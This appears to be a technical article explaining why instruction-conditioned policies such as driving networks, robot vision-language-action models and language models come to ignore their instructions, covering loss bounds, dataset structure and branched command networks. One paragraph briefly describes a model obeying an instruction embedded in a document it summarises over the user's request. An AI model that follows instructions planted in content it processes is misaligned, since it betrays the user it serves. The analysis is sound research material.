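# Why instruction-conditioned policies learn to ignore their instructions

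## What does it mean for a policy to ignore its instruction?

An instruction-conditioned policy is a program, today usually a neural network, that chooses a machine's next action based on what the machine currently observes and what someone has told it to do. Such policies steer cars and move robot arms, and the language models behind chat assistants also qualify if writing text counts as acting. After training, many of these policies act mostly on the observation. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example with π0, a general-purpose robot policy. After further training in which camera viewpoint A always came with instruction C and viewpoint B with instruction D, the robot did C when asked to do D from viewpoint A.

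### Observation, instruction, action

The observation $o$ is everything the policy receives apart from the instruction, such as camera images, the car's speed, the robot's joint angles, or the text a language model has to work on. The instruction $c$ says which task to perform. (Engineers call it a command when it comes from a short fixed list such as left, right and straight, hence the letter.) The policy uses both to produce an action $a$, such as a steering angle or a small movement of the gripper. Many policies assign probabilities to possible actions, so the usual notation is $\pi(a \mid o, c)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ and instruction $c$. The letter π stands for "policy"; π0 and its successor π0.5 are particular models.

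The usual way to train such a policy is imitation learning. An expert drives the car or guides the arm while a computer records what the sensors registered, which task the expert was carrying out and what the expert did. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until its output $F$ lies close to the recorded actions. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, wrote the objective for cars as

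$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the recorded moments and $\ell$ measures the error, in their case the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. The sum compares actions with actions. It has no term for how the network arrived at its output, so a network that reproduces the expert's steering without using $c$ scores exactly as well as one that reproduces it by using $c$.

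### Why a policy needs an instruction at all

A policy can do a good deal without an instruction input. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a small network that used a coarse video image and a laser range finder to steer a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second. It needed no instruction on a single road, because the image determines where the middle of the road is. At a fork, however, the network could output two widely separated directions, one for each branch, and the steering then often oscillated between them.

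The problem comes from the task, not the size of the network. If a driver reaches the same fork on two days with different destinations, the two recordings have the same image but different steering, and both are correct. No function of the image alone can reproduce both. A network that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error will settle near the average of the two, which steers the car between the branches. Codevilla and colleagues also pointed out that even if the network settled on one branch, the passenger would have no way to ask for the other. They therefore gave the network a command along with the image, so that the fork together with "left" has one right answer. But they noticed that a network that receives the command as one more input "is not forced to take the commands into account".

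The fork argument also shows where an instruction is unnecessary. Between junctions, the road determines the steering, so an instruction to turn left in half a kilometre doesn't change how the car should steer now.

In these cars, the observation is a camera image and usually the speed, and the instruction is one of four commands: follow the road, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a sentence as its instruction instead. Its builders start with a network trained on images and text, then train it on robot recordings to map camera images and a request such as "put the soup in the basket" to short sequences of arm movements. π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT are VLAs that researchers often test.

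Language models fit the scheme less obviously. *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early method for producing their training data, joins an instruction to the input it applies to and trains the model to imitate the recorded output through ordinary supervised learning. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes such data as triples of instruction, additional input and expected answer, which correspond to $c$, $o$ and $a$. The correspondence is imperfect in two ways. The additional input can be empty, which leaves the model no observation to rely on instead, so the failure can hardly arise. The model also receives the instruction and input as one run of text, so how clearly they are separated depends on the wording.

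### Ignoring, defined by intervention

A table has a mug on the left, a bowl on the right and a robot arm at rest between them, within reach of both. If someone asks for the mug and the arm picks it up, this is little evidence that the request mattered, since the arm might pick up the mug whatever anyone says. To find out, we can return everything to its starting position, with the same camera image and joint angles, then ask for the bowl and see whether the arm goes elsewhere.

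A policy ignores its instruction in a given situation if changing the instruction, with the observation fixed, barely changes the distribution of its actions, even though the new instruction is feasible and calls for a different action. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for VLAs in *When Vision Overrides Language* and call the new instruction counterfactual. The new instruction must be feasible because we can't learn whether an arm ignores instructions from its failure to fetch a bowl that isn't on the table. It must also call for a different action because otherwise an unchanged action can be correct. For example, "turn left at the next intersection" and "turn right at the next intersection" call for the same steering while the intersection is still far off.

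The definition needs an intervention because records of normal operation can't establish whether the policy uses its instruction. If every recording of one table comes with a request for the mug, and every recording of another comes with a request for a bowl, the logged actions can match the instructions perfectly whether or not the instructions influenced them.

A policy that acts without a meaningful instruction may still respond to one. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested policies on altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. When a meaningless string of letters replaced the request to put the salad dressing in the basket, the arm made nearly the same movement as before. The policy could therefore act without an instruction, but this test didn't show how it would respond to a different, meaningful one. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested a fine-tuned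 version of the VLA GR00T N1.7. When the experimenters swapped the instruction for that of another task in the same scene, the policy carried out the new task in 92% of episodes. It also started moving when the instruction was empty or impossible to carry out, so the instruction determined which task the robot performed but not whether it moved.

### A matter of degree, and of the moment

How far a new instruction shifts the action can vary continuously. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a transmission ratio, the share of the required change in movement that the policy actually makes. The ratio is 1 if the arm redirects fully and 0 if it carries on as before. In one test, two identical bowls stood in different places, and the experimenters switched the instruction from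 one bowl to the other. π0 and π0.5 followed the switch in 80 of 80 trials when it came at the very start, but in 2 of 80 when it came 15 control steps later, although the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps away from closing on a bowl.

A network can thus follow its instruction in one state and ignore it a moment later, with no change to its parameters. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Causeway* using the fixed-observation comparison. At points along a movement, they gave the policy the old instruction and then the new one, and measured the difference between the resulting actions. In three VLAs, the difference shrank by a factor of ten to a hundred before the gripper touched anything. Elapsed time doesn't determine whether the policy follows its instruction, though. During one task, the number of instructions that could still send the arm to their target object fell from ten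 to two, then rose to four as the arm moved on.

Something similar holds for language agents, models that work through a task step by step in a software environment. For them the current state of the environment and the history of earlier steps make up the observation. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the models that they could ask for clarification. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 99.7% of its responses where the context suggested a concrete next step, and in 28.9% where a choice was still open. (This is deletion again, so it shows where the model can do without a task description, and not what it would do with a different one.)

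Whether a policy follows its instruction depends as much on the scene as on the moment, so saying that it does means little without specifying the scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) swapped instructions in a LIBERO scene that serves ten different tasks in training, and OpenVLA-OFT did the newly named task in 97% of episodes. Fang and colleagues gave the same kind of model new instructions in scenes where it had learned only particular tasks. It completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%.

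### Failures that look the same from outside

Inability may partly explain that 0.4%, since Fang and colleagues chose tasks for which the policies had seen few or no demonstrations in those scenes. They checked this in one group of tasks by removing the object that belonged to the trained task. With the instructions unchanged, average success across three VLAs rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had therefore caused some failures on tasks the policies could do, though the remaining failures may well reflect a lack of skill. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer case in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They changed only the name of the fruit in the instruction, and π0.5 reached for the original fruit in 10 of 10 episodes. Its movement was competent and directed, without the fumbling expected from an arm that cannot do a task.

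For language models, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, try to exclude failures caused by inability. They ask each multiple-choice question twice, first for the correct option and then for an incorrect one, and count failures only on questions the model got right the first time. On reading comprehension, the smallest model they tested (0.8 billion parameters) gave the correct option on about 96% of those questions when asked for an incorrect one, while the largest (27 billion) did so on about 4%. This method rules out ignorance of the answer, but the small model may still have failed to understand such an odd request.

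Misreading an instruction is different from ignoring it, because a policy that misreads still responds to the words. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six VLAs for a different object in a familiar scene. Three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, went where the scene's original task had always taken the arm. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut, and it is ignoring in the full sense. π0 and two related models mostly went to where the requested object had stood in training, although it now stood elsewhere. This is an instruction shortcut. If someone swaps the mug and the bowl on the table and then asks for the bowl, an arm with an instruction shortcut goes to the right, where the bowl used to be, and picks up the mug. If asked for the mug, it goes left. It fetches the wrong object both times, but it isn't ignoring the instruction, because the words determine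 where it goes.

A policy can also react to differences in wording that should not matter. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) shows that π0 and π0.5 can have significantly different success rates on two instructions that have the same goal and differ by a single edit. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) therefore tests two properties with the physical situation fixed: the decision should stay the same when the instruction is reworded and change when the task changes. All four language models tested did better on rewording. A policy that ignored its instructions entirely would pass the rewording test, so passing it is not evidence that the instruction had any effect.

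Conflicts between instructions are harder to distinguish from ignoring. Suppose a user asks a language model to summarise a document that contains an instruction to do something else. If the model follows the document's instruction instead, changing only the user's request might leave the output unchanged, just as it would if the model ignored the request. To tell the two cases apart, one also has to remove the document's instruction and check whether the user's request then affects the output.

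Refusal is an easier case to classify. A model that declines a request does so because of what the request says, and it would answer a harmless one, so its output depends heavily on the instruction even though it doesn't do what the user asked. The robot policies above tend to fail in the opposite way, producing actions that depend little on the instruction. When *LIBERO-PRO* removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood.

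### Why a high success rate does not rule it out

If the instruction in every test at the table with the mug and the bowl is to fetch the mug, a policy that always fetches the mug scores 100%. Much of LIBERO is built this way. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examined its task files and found that in the Long suite, eight of the nine scenes belong to exactly one task each, so recognising the scene is nearly enough to identify the task. In the Goal suite, by contrast, ten tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't show which one the user wants.

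Fang and colleagues measured the consequence by running the policies with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate went from 94.5% to 85.0% on Long and from 98.4% to 98.2% on Object, both suites where the scene reveals the task. On Goal it fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, about what a policy would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. π0 lost most of its success on every suite, and scored only 26.8% on Object. A policy can do without its instruction when the scene reveals the task, but evidently not every policy does, although some of π0's drop may have occurred because an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input.

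*LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA from images alone. Across 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with language. Since a policy that has never received an instruction can do nearly as well on these tasks, we cannot tell from the score whether the version trained with language uses its instructions at all.

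## When does training give a policy no reason to use the instruction?

Imitation learning changes a network only in ways that lower its loss, so it favors using the instruction only if doing so lowers the loss. We can calculate how much the instruction can lower the loss from the recordings alone, before training anything.

### What the instruction adds to the observation

Let $O$, $C$ and $A$ stand for the observation, the instruction and the expert's action as they vary across the recordings. Entropy measures how uncertain one of them is. For the instruction it is

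$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

in bits, where $p(c)$ is the share of recordings with instruction $c$. If requests for the mug and the bowl are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit. If every request is for the mug, it is 0, and ten equally common tasks give 3.32 bits.

The conditional entropy $H(C \mid O)$ is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the observation is known. It is zero when a person looking only at the camera images could always name the task.

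Conditional mutual information compares two such uncertainties:

$$I(A;C \mid O) = H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O,C)$$

The conditional mutual information $I(A;C \mid O)$ measures how much the instruction reduces our uncertainty about the action once we know the observation. By symmetry, it also equals $H(C \mid O) - H(C \mid O,A)$, the amount by which seeing the action reduces our uncertainty about the instruction. Since $H(C \mid O,A)$ can't be negative, $I(A;C \mid O)$ can't exceed $H(C \mid O)$. So if we can reliably guess the instruction from the observation, knowing it does little to reduce our uncertainty about the action.

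### The price of ignoring it

Policies that output probabilities often train on log loss, $-\log_2 \pi(a \mid o,c)$, which is small when the policy gave a high probability to what the expert did. Giving the expert's action a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one eighth costs 3. Averaged over the recordings, the loss of any policy splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 \pi(A \mid O,C)] = H(A \mid O,C) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid O,C)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid O,C)\big)\big]$$

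The first part is the expert's own unpredictability, which no policy can remove. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities $\pi$ are from the expert's $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the lowest possible loss with the instruction is $H(A \mid O,C)$.

The same argument applies to a policy that receives only the observation. Its best choice is to reproduce $p(a \mid o) = \sum_c p(c \mid o)\,p(a \mid o,c)$, the mixture of everything the expert did in that situation under all instructions, and its lowest loss is $H(A \mid O)$. Subtracting one minimum from the other gives the price of ignoring the instruction:

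$$H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O,C) = I(A;C \mid O) \le H(C \mid O)$$

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, define the benefit of extra information, for any loss function, as how much it lowers a predictor's best achievable loss. Under log loss, that benefit is the conditional mutual information. They also prove that when the target has at least three possible values, conditional mutual information is the only measure of benefit, up to a constant factor, that never rises when someone merely repackages the target.

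Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, bring the argument to VLAs. They assume that in most frames the image almost determines the instruction, so that $H(C \mid O)$ is at most some small $\epsilon$. The best vision-only policy then has a loss at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best policy with language. (*LangForce* states the same bound under the name "information collapse".)

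### Two instructions at one table

Take the table with the mug and the bowl, the arm at rest between them, and suppose that most recordings of this table come with a request for the mug. The more dependable that habit, the less a policy loses by relying on it:

| Share of requests that are for the mug | Highest possible price at the moment of choice (bits) | Average over all frames if 5% are moments of choice (bits) |
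|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.014 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.004 |

The middle column is $H(C \mid O)$. Ignoring the instruction raises the policy's loss by this full amount only if the expert's next movement shows which object was wanted. If the first few centimetres towards either object look alike, the loss rises by less.

The last column matters because the training loss is an average over frames, and in most frames the instruction adds nothing, for one of two reasons. On the approach to a fork, the camera may not reveal the command, but the command doesn't affect the action yet. Once an arm is halfway to the mug, the request does determine the next movement, but the arm's position already reveals the request. The instruction adds information only at the decision point in between, where it affects the action and the observation doesn't yet reveal it. Chen, Tian and colleagues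 argue in *ReSteer* that collecting demonstrations one task at a time leaves language informative for only a small fraction of each execution. They also use $I(A;C \mid O)$ to measure trained policies. The 5% in the table is only an illustration, but at that share a penalty of 0.286 bits averages out to about 0.014 bits per frame.

An average error this small can include complete failure on one instruction. In the 95% case, a policy that always fetches the mug is wrong in only one recording out of twenty, but those errors cover every request for the bowl.

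### Squared error

Codevilla and colleagues trained their cars on squared error, and the same subtraction works there. The best prediction with the instruction is the expert's mean action for that observation and instruction. Without the instruction, it is the mean over all instructions given in that situation. The price is the average squared distance between the two, which is the expected variance of the mean action across instructions:

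$$\mathbb{E}_O\big[\mathrm{Var}_{C \mid O}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid O,C]\big)\big]$$

If two instructions have mean actions a distance $d$ apart, and the more common one is given with probability $p$, ignoring the instruction adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the mean squared error. When the two branches of a fork call for steering angles 40 degrees apart, the increase is 400 square degrees if the commands are equally common, 76 if one of them accounts for 95% of cases, and about 16 at 99%. It falls faster than the log-loss ceiling. At 99%, the increase in squared error is 4% of its value at even odds, compared with 8% for log loss.

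Unlike log loss, squared error also depends on $d$. Two cups standing a centimetre apart require almost the same reach, so confusing them adds almost nothing to the squared error, even if the user was equally likely to ask for either cup and cares a great deal which one arrives.

π0 and similar VLAs train on a squared error of a different kind, known as flow matching. The network sees a noisy version of the expert's action and predicts the direction that leads from the noise to the action. The formula still holds if we count the noisy action as part of the observation, which makes the price smaller wherever the noise is light enough for the action to show through.

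*LangForce* gives a rough idea of the gap on real recordings. On two large robot datasets, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, its flow-matching loss was 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it. *LangForce* presents the two as comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so on these data training did have a reason to use language. (Both are losses that particular networks reached, not the lowest possible ones, so their difference only estimates the price.)

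### How well real scenes predict the task

Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to an imbalance in robot data, because a demonstration contains many frames and actions but only one sentence. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument, stating that visual and action diversity is at least $T$ times higher than language diversity for a demonstration of $T$ frames. But the bound depends on $H(C \mid O)$, not on the number of frames. A dataset can have thousands of frames per sentence while each scene still allows many different tasks.

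The LIBERO benchmark shows the difference because every suite pairs each demonstration with one sentence. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with and without language. The version without language had never received an instruction, so its failures can't be due to an unfamiliar empty instruction. They also trained a classifier to predict the task from the policy's visual features, and tested it on the first frame of each episode.

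In the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, the classifier without language was right 8.6% of the time, about what guessing would give. The policy without language succeeded in 9.2% of trials, against 95.8% with language. On the other three suites, removing language lowered success by at most 11.2 percentage points. In RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, each scene identifies its task. There the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time without any instruction, and the policy trained without language did about 2.7 points better than the one trained with it. That advantage may be noise, since each version had a single training run, but removing language clearly did not hurt. By Fano's inequality, the classifier's 0.04% error rate in the plainer of RoboTwin's two settings implies that $H(C \mid O)$ is at most about 0.007 bits at the first frame. In the Goal suite,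 with ten equally common tasks, $H(C \mid O)$ is 3.32 bits.

### When the price is zero

In the earlier example, a mug and a bowl stand on each of two tables, but in training the first table is always paired with a request for the mug and the second with a request for the bowl. We call a policy obedient if it fetches what the user names, and deaf if it always fetches the mug at the first table and the bowl at the second.

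| Situation | In the training data? | Obedient policy fetches | Deaf policy fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, "mug" | Yes | Mug | Mug |
| Second table, "bowl" | Yes | Bowl | Bowl |
| First table, "bowl" | No | Bowl | Mug |
| Second table, "mug" | No | Mug | Bowl |

The two policies act identically in every situation that occurs in training, so they have the same loss, whatever the loss function. More recordings of the same kind can't distinguish them, and neither can a validation set drawn from those recordings. Statisticians say that the data fail to identify the policy. The obedient and deaf policies differ only under the counterfactual instructions in the last two rows. Any behaviour in those rows fits the data equally well, so the data don't restrict the choice to these two policies.

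This allows a policy to ignore the instruction but doesn't cause it to. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that the shortcut "causes the final learned model to be" vision-only.

 

Their inequality shows only that the best policy with language has a loss no higher than the best policy without it, which doesn't imply that a trained policy will ignore the instruction. To reach that conclusion, they add that the vision-only policy is simpler, which is a premise about how networks learn rather than about the data. π0's results on LIBERO's Object suite suggest that not every policy ignores the instruction when the scene reveals the task.

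Training gives a policy a reason to use the instruction whenever ignoring it raises the loss, even slightly. If even 1% of the recordings at the first table come with a request for the bowl, a policy that ignores the instruction is no longer among those with the lowest loss. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network that minimised the loss would have to follow both requests. Actual training stops early and uses a finite number of demonstrations, so a difference of 0.004 bits per frame may have little effect.

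### How data collection ties the scene to the task

Much of the correlation between scenes and instructions arises because it is convenient for an operator to set up a scene, repeat one task in it many times, and then move on to the next. As a result, when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is nearly always "open the cabinet". Even when an object allows two tasks, its state often indicates which one the instruction names. If a drawer is already open, for example, the instruction is probably to close it.

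Merging datasets can also give a policy no reason to use the instruction. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million robot episodes that different laboratories recorded with their own robots, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its datasets. All three instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another of its datasets.

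To explain this, they model a merged dataset with two variables: $u$ for what matters to the task, such as the instruction and the target object, and $v$ for what doesn't, such as viewpoint and background. Two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data. Within each laboratory $u$ and $v$ are independent, and the laboratories have no values of either in common. The viewpoint then reveals which laboratory made the recording, and nothing more about the task. That is worth exactly 1 bit, so $I(u;v) = 1$. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies:

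$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C_{\text{div}}+4}$$

Here $C_{\text{div}}$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within each of the two laboratories. If each laboratory uses two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints, $C_{\text{div}}$ is 4 and the normalised information is 0.5. With eight of each, $C_{\text{div}}$ rises to 12 and the normalised information falls to 0.25.

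More variety within each laboratory thus lowers the normalised figure, but the viewpoint still reveals the same 1 bit about the instruction. How much ignoring the instruction raises the loss depends on $H(u \mid v)$, the uncertainty that remains about the instruction $u$ given $v$, everything in the scene that could reveal it. This is 1 bit in the first case and 3 bits in the second, and the whole increase comes from the extra tasks, not the extra viewpoints. Xing and colleagues nevertheless found in simulation that widening each dataset's range of viewpoints weakened the shortcut. If the two ranges did not overlap, that effect can't have come from the lowest achievable loss and must have come from what was easier for the networks to learn.

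Their second proposition covers laboratories that share some tasks or viewpoints, and gives an upper bound on $\bar I$ that falls to zero when they share all of them. The proposition omits a condition that the bound needs: shared values must be equally common in both laboratories. Suppose both laboratories use the mug and the bowl, and both film from the left and the right. The first uses the mug 90% of the time and, independently, films from the left 90% of the time. The second does each 10% of the time, also independently. The laboratories share every task and viewpoint, so the bound is zero, but the viewpoint still carries 0.32 bits of information about the task. Sharing tasks between laboratories helps, but how often each laboratory records them also matters.

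The assumption of independence within a laboratory also sometimes fails. Xing and colleagues describe three of the constituent datasets. In Language Table, only the lighting changes, and it does so rarely and independently of the task, which does no harm. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, the background changed over time as people moved about, and the tasks happened to change with it. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. In cases like the last two, adding scenes can make the problem worse, because the policy can identify the task from each new scene without using the instruction.

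Across the collection, they examined 27 constituent datasets. To assess visual and instruction diversity, they passed the first image of each episode, and each instruction, through pretrained networks and measured how widely the features spread. Both were far lower than in common image and image-text datasets. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset built for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. Most of the 27 contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one dataset, and only 3.7% of dataset pairs share any task.

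These measurements show that the datasets are narrow and separate, as the model assumes, but they don't measure $H(C \mid O)$ itself. The counts of shared tasks probably also overstate the separation, since instructions in different datasets are similar in meaning, and many involve picking, placing, opening or closing.

### The same structure in two older problems

Researchers had seen networks ignore a redundant input well before VLAs. For example, a variational autoencoder summarises each item, such as a sentence, in a short list of numbers called a latent variable $z$, and trains a decoder to rebuild the item from $z$. A decoder for text usually produces one word at a time and receives the preceding words as well as $z$. According to *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), Bowman and colleagues reported in 2016 that such decoders often ignore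 $z$, a failure known as posterior collapse. *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) explains that the next word is nearly independent of $z$ given the preceding words. This explanation carries over directly to instruction-conditioned policies, where the preceding words correspond to the observation, $z$ to the instruction, and the next word to the action.

The parallel is imperfect because the usual objective for these models penalizes storing information in $z$, while ordinary imitation learning doesn't penalize using an instruction. But Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, show that collapse can occur without this penalty. They fit a flexible two-component model to 5,000 points in two clusters, where $z$ says which component a point belongs to. One best fit gives each cluster its own component. Another makes both components identical,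 each covering all the data, so that $z$ has no effect. Both reach the same maximum likelihood, just as the obedient and deaf policies reach the same loss. They also prove a general theorem, which follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines, that the posterior collapses exactly when the likelihood doesn't depend on $z$.

The second case is meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. The examples identify the task, as an instruction would. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that the network may ignore the examples if the input already identifies the task. In the paper's simplest experiment, the network predicted points on a sine wave whose height varied from task to task. Two standard methods, MAML and conditional neural processes, learned to infer the height from the examples. When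 the input included the height, both methods ignored the examples and failed on new waves for which the supplied height was wrong.

A more realistic task was to say how far an object in a picture had turned from its reference position. For a new object, only the examples reveal that position, but with just 50 objects in training, a network can recognise each one and remember its position. In a third experiment, with handwritten characters, each character kept the same label throughout training. MAML then classified new characters correctly 7.8% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 options. A version with a penalty on the information stored in its weights reached 83.3%. The usual precaution is to reshuffle the labels for every task, so that the network can't work out a character's label from the image alone. Similarly, a fork in the road gives a driving policy a reason to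 use its instruction, because the same view can call for different turns.

Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as zero conditional mutual information between the network's prediction and the examples, given the input. Their definition concerns the network's output, whereas $I(A;C \mid O)$ above concerns the expert's. The definition also has to cover combinations of input and examples that never occurred in training. Otherwise, when the input determines which examples the network receives, the network would count as ignoring them even if it uses them.

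In the rotation task, some training runs produced networks that used the examples and others produced networks that ignored them. The networks that ignored them had lower training error. This is consistent with the derivation, which compares the best possible predictors with and without the extra input. The networks that used the examples evidently didn't reach the lowest error possible with that input, perhaps because estimating a reference position from a few pictures is harder than remembering it. Whether a network learned to use the examples depended partly on its random starting weights and the randomness of the training steps.

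## What happened when driving policies were first given commands?

When Codevilla and colleagues trained cars to take turn commands in 2017, they found that it mattered where in the network the command went. We might expect any network with a command input to learn to use it, because the same view of a junction can call for different turns, and a policy that ignores its command there makes large errors.

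### Two ways to connect a command

Both networks receive a camera image $x$, the car's speed $v$ and one of four commands $c$. One part of each network, $I$, turns the image into a list of features, and a smaller part, $M$, does the same for the speed.

In the "command input" network, a third part, $K$, turns the command into features too. The network joins the three lists end to end, and a final module $A$ computes the steering angle and acceleration:

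$$F = A\big(I(x),\, M(v),\, K(c)\big)$$

The final module processes the command features in the same way as the image and speed features. If training leaves the weights on the command features close to zero, the car drives using only the image and speed. This is why Codevilla and colleagues remarked that nothing forces such a network to use its commands.

The "branched" network has no $K$. It has four final modules with separate weights, and the command selects which of them drives the car:

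$$F = A_c\big(I(x),\, M(v)\big)$$

During training, only the selected module contributes to the error, so the left-turn module learns only from moments when the driver had signalled left. All four modules still share the same image and speed features.

### Two hours of driving

The training data came from two hours of human driving in one town of CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The driver gave each command by pressing a button on the steering wheel once the next turn became clear, much like using a turn signal. For about 12 minutes of the driving, software nudged the steering off course so that the network could learn from the driver's corrections. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced the simulator, used the same four commands with about 14 hours of driving.

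Codevilla and colleagues tested the networks on 50 routes in the training town and 50 in a town the networks had never seen. A route planner issued the commands, and the car had to reach its destination within a time limit. They also trained one network that received no command and another that received an arrow pointing to the destination.

| Network | Success, training town | Success, new town | Km between infractions, training town | Km between infractions, new town |
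|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branched | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |
| Command input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Arrow to destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |

The car with the arrow did little better than the car with no command, even though it responded to its instruction. It eventually left the road while heading straight for the destination.

Codevilla and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a one-fifth-scale truck on a residential course with 14 junctions. Averaged over three runs, the branched truck missed no turns and the command-input truck missed 11.1%. A turn counted as missed only if the truck failed it twice. The command-input truck took 4:13 to finish, compared with 2:19 for the branched truck, perhaps partly because it needed more second attempts.

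Balancing the training data also helped. Each small batch of recorded moments used to adjust the networks contained equal numbers of all four commands. In ordinary driving, "follow the road" covers most of the time. If the other three commands made up 10% of the recording, balancing would raise their share to 75%, and ignoring them would add about 7.5 times as much to the average training error. Both command networks were trained this way, so balancing doesn't explain the difference between them. But the 78% doesn't measure how well command input would work on ordinary, unbalanced driving data.

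### Underweighted rather than ignored

The results suggest that the command-input network used the command but gave it too little weight. A car that ignored its commands completely should do about as well as the one that never received any, which reached 20% and 26% of its destinations. The command-input car reached 78% and 52%, much closer to the branched car. The truck's course called for left, straight and right about equally often, so a truck that always did the same thing would have been right at about a third of the junctions. The command-input truck eventually got almost nine in ten right.

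Even the evidence for underweighting is modest. The two networks differ by only five routes in one town and six in the other, and chance could account for a good part of that gap. Reaching a destination also takes driving skill. Without the 12 minutes of corrections, the branched car's success rate fell from 88% to 56% in the training town and from 64% to 22% in the new one, much larger drops than removing the branches caused.

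A policy can also miss a turn for reasons unrelated to the command. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) drove a full-size car through a European city with a network that received the command at several stages and had no branches. With a single forward camera, it made 74% of left turns and 87% of right turns. It tended to drive past narrow side roads, which Hawke and colleagues attributed to the camera not seeing that part of the scene. Versions with side cameras mostly avoided this error, although their overall turning success was about the same.

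Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019) found a wider gap in a retest, reported in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*. The published code for the branched car included hand-written rules that smoothed its turns and kept it from stopping. Without these rules, the branched network reached 73% of destinations in the training town and 54% in the new one, compared with 56% and 32% for plain command input. With the rules, the branched network reached 84% and 61%. The branches therefore helped, but some of the original car's success came from the hand-written rules.

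When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the commands at random, the success of the network that received commands as a plain input fell from 56% to 13% in the training town. Wrong commands would not have affected a network that ignored them, so this result suggests that the network was using its commands. That conflicts with their statement that plain command input "often" leads the network to ignore the command.

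### What a switch guarantees

A switch gives each command its own parameters in the last part of the network, which prevents one kind of failure. In a command-input network, left and right turns adjust the same weights, so until the network learns to tell the commands apart, its best output at a junction is close to an average of the two. A branched network avoids this averaging because its left-turn module never trains on right turns.

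Giving each command its own parameters doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow commands, however. Suppose the driver had turned left only at junctions with a church and right only at junctions with a petrol station. The left-turn module would have no training examples with petrol stations, so the data wouldn't determine what it did when told to turn left at one. It might turn left, or it might follow whichever road looked most like those in its training examples.

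Using the command to switch between modules can also make a car follow commands that don't fit the road. A module trained only on left turns can learn to turn left without checking that there is a road to turn into. When Wang and colleagues commanded a turn on a straight stretch with no side road, the branched car drove off the road. When they commanded it to stay in its lane at a T-junction, it drove into the barrier at the end. The command-input car failed in the same ways, which is further evidence that it was using its commands. Following commands without checking the road resembles the instruction shortcut in robot arms.

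The switch also has practical drawbacks. It needs a fixed list of commands, and every addition requires another module and enough examples to train it. With four commands in balanced batches, each module learns from only a quarter of every batch. A passenger's request to "stop behind the white van" doesn't match any of the modules. The command-input design can in principle accept any instruction that can be turned into numbers, but Codevilla and colleagues left natural language to future work.

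### Doing without the switch, or softening it

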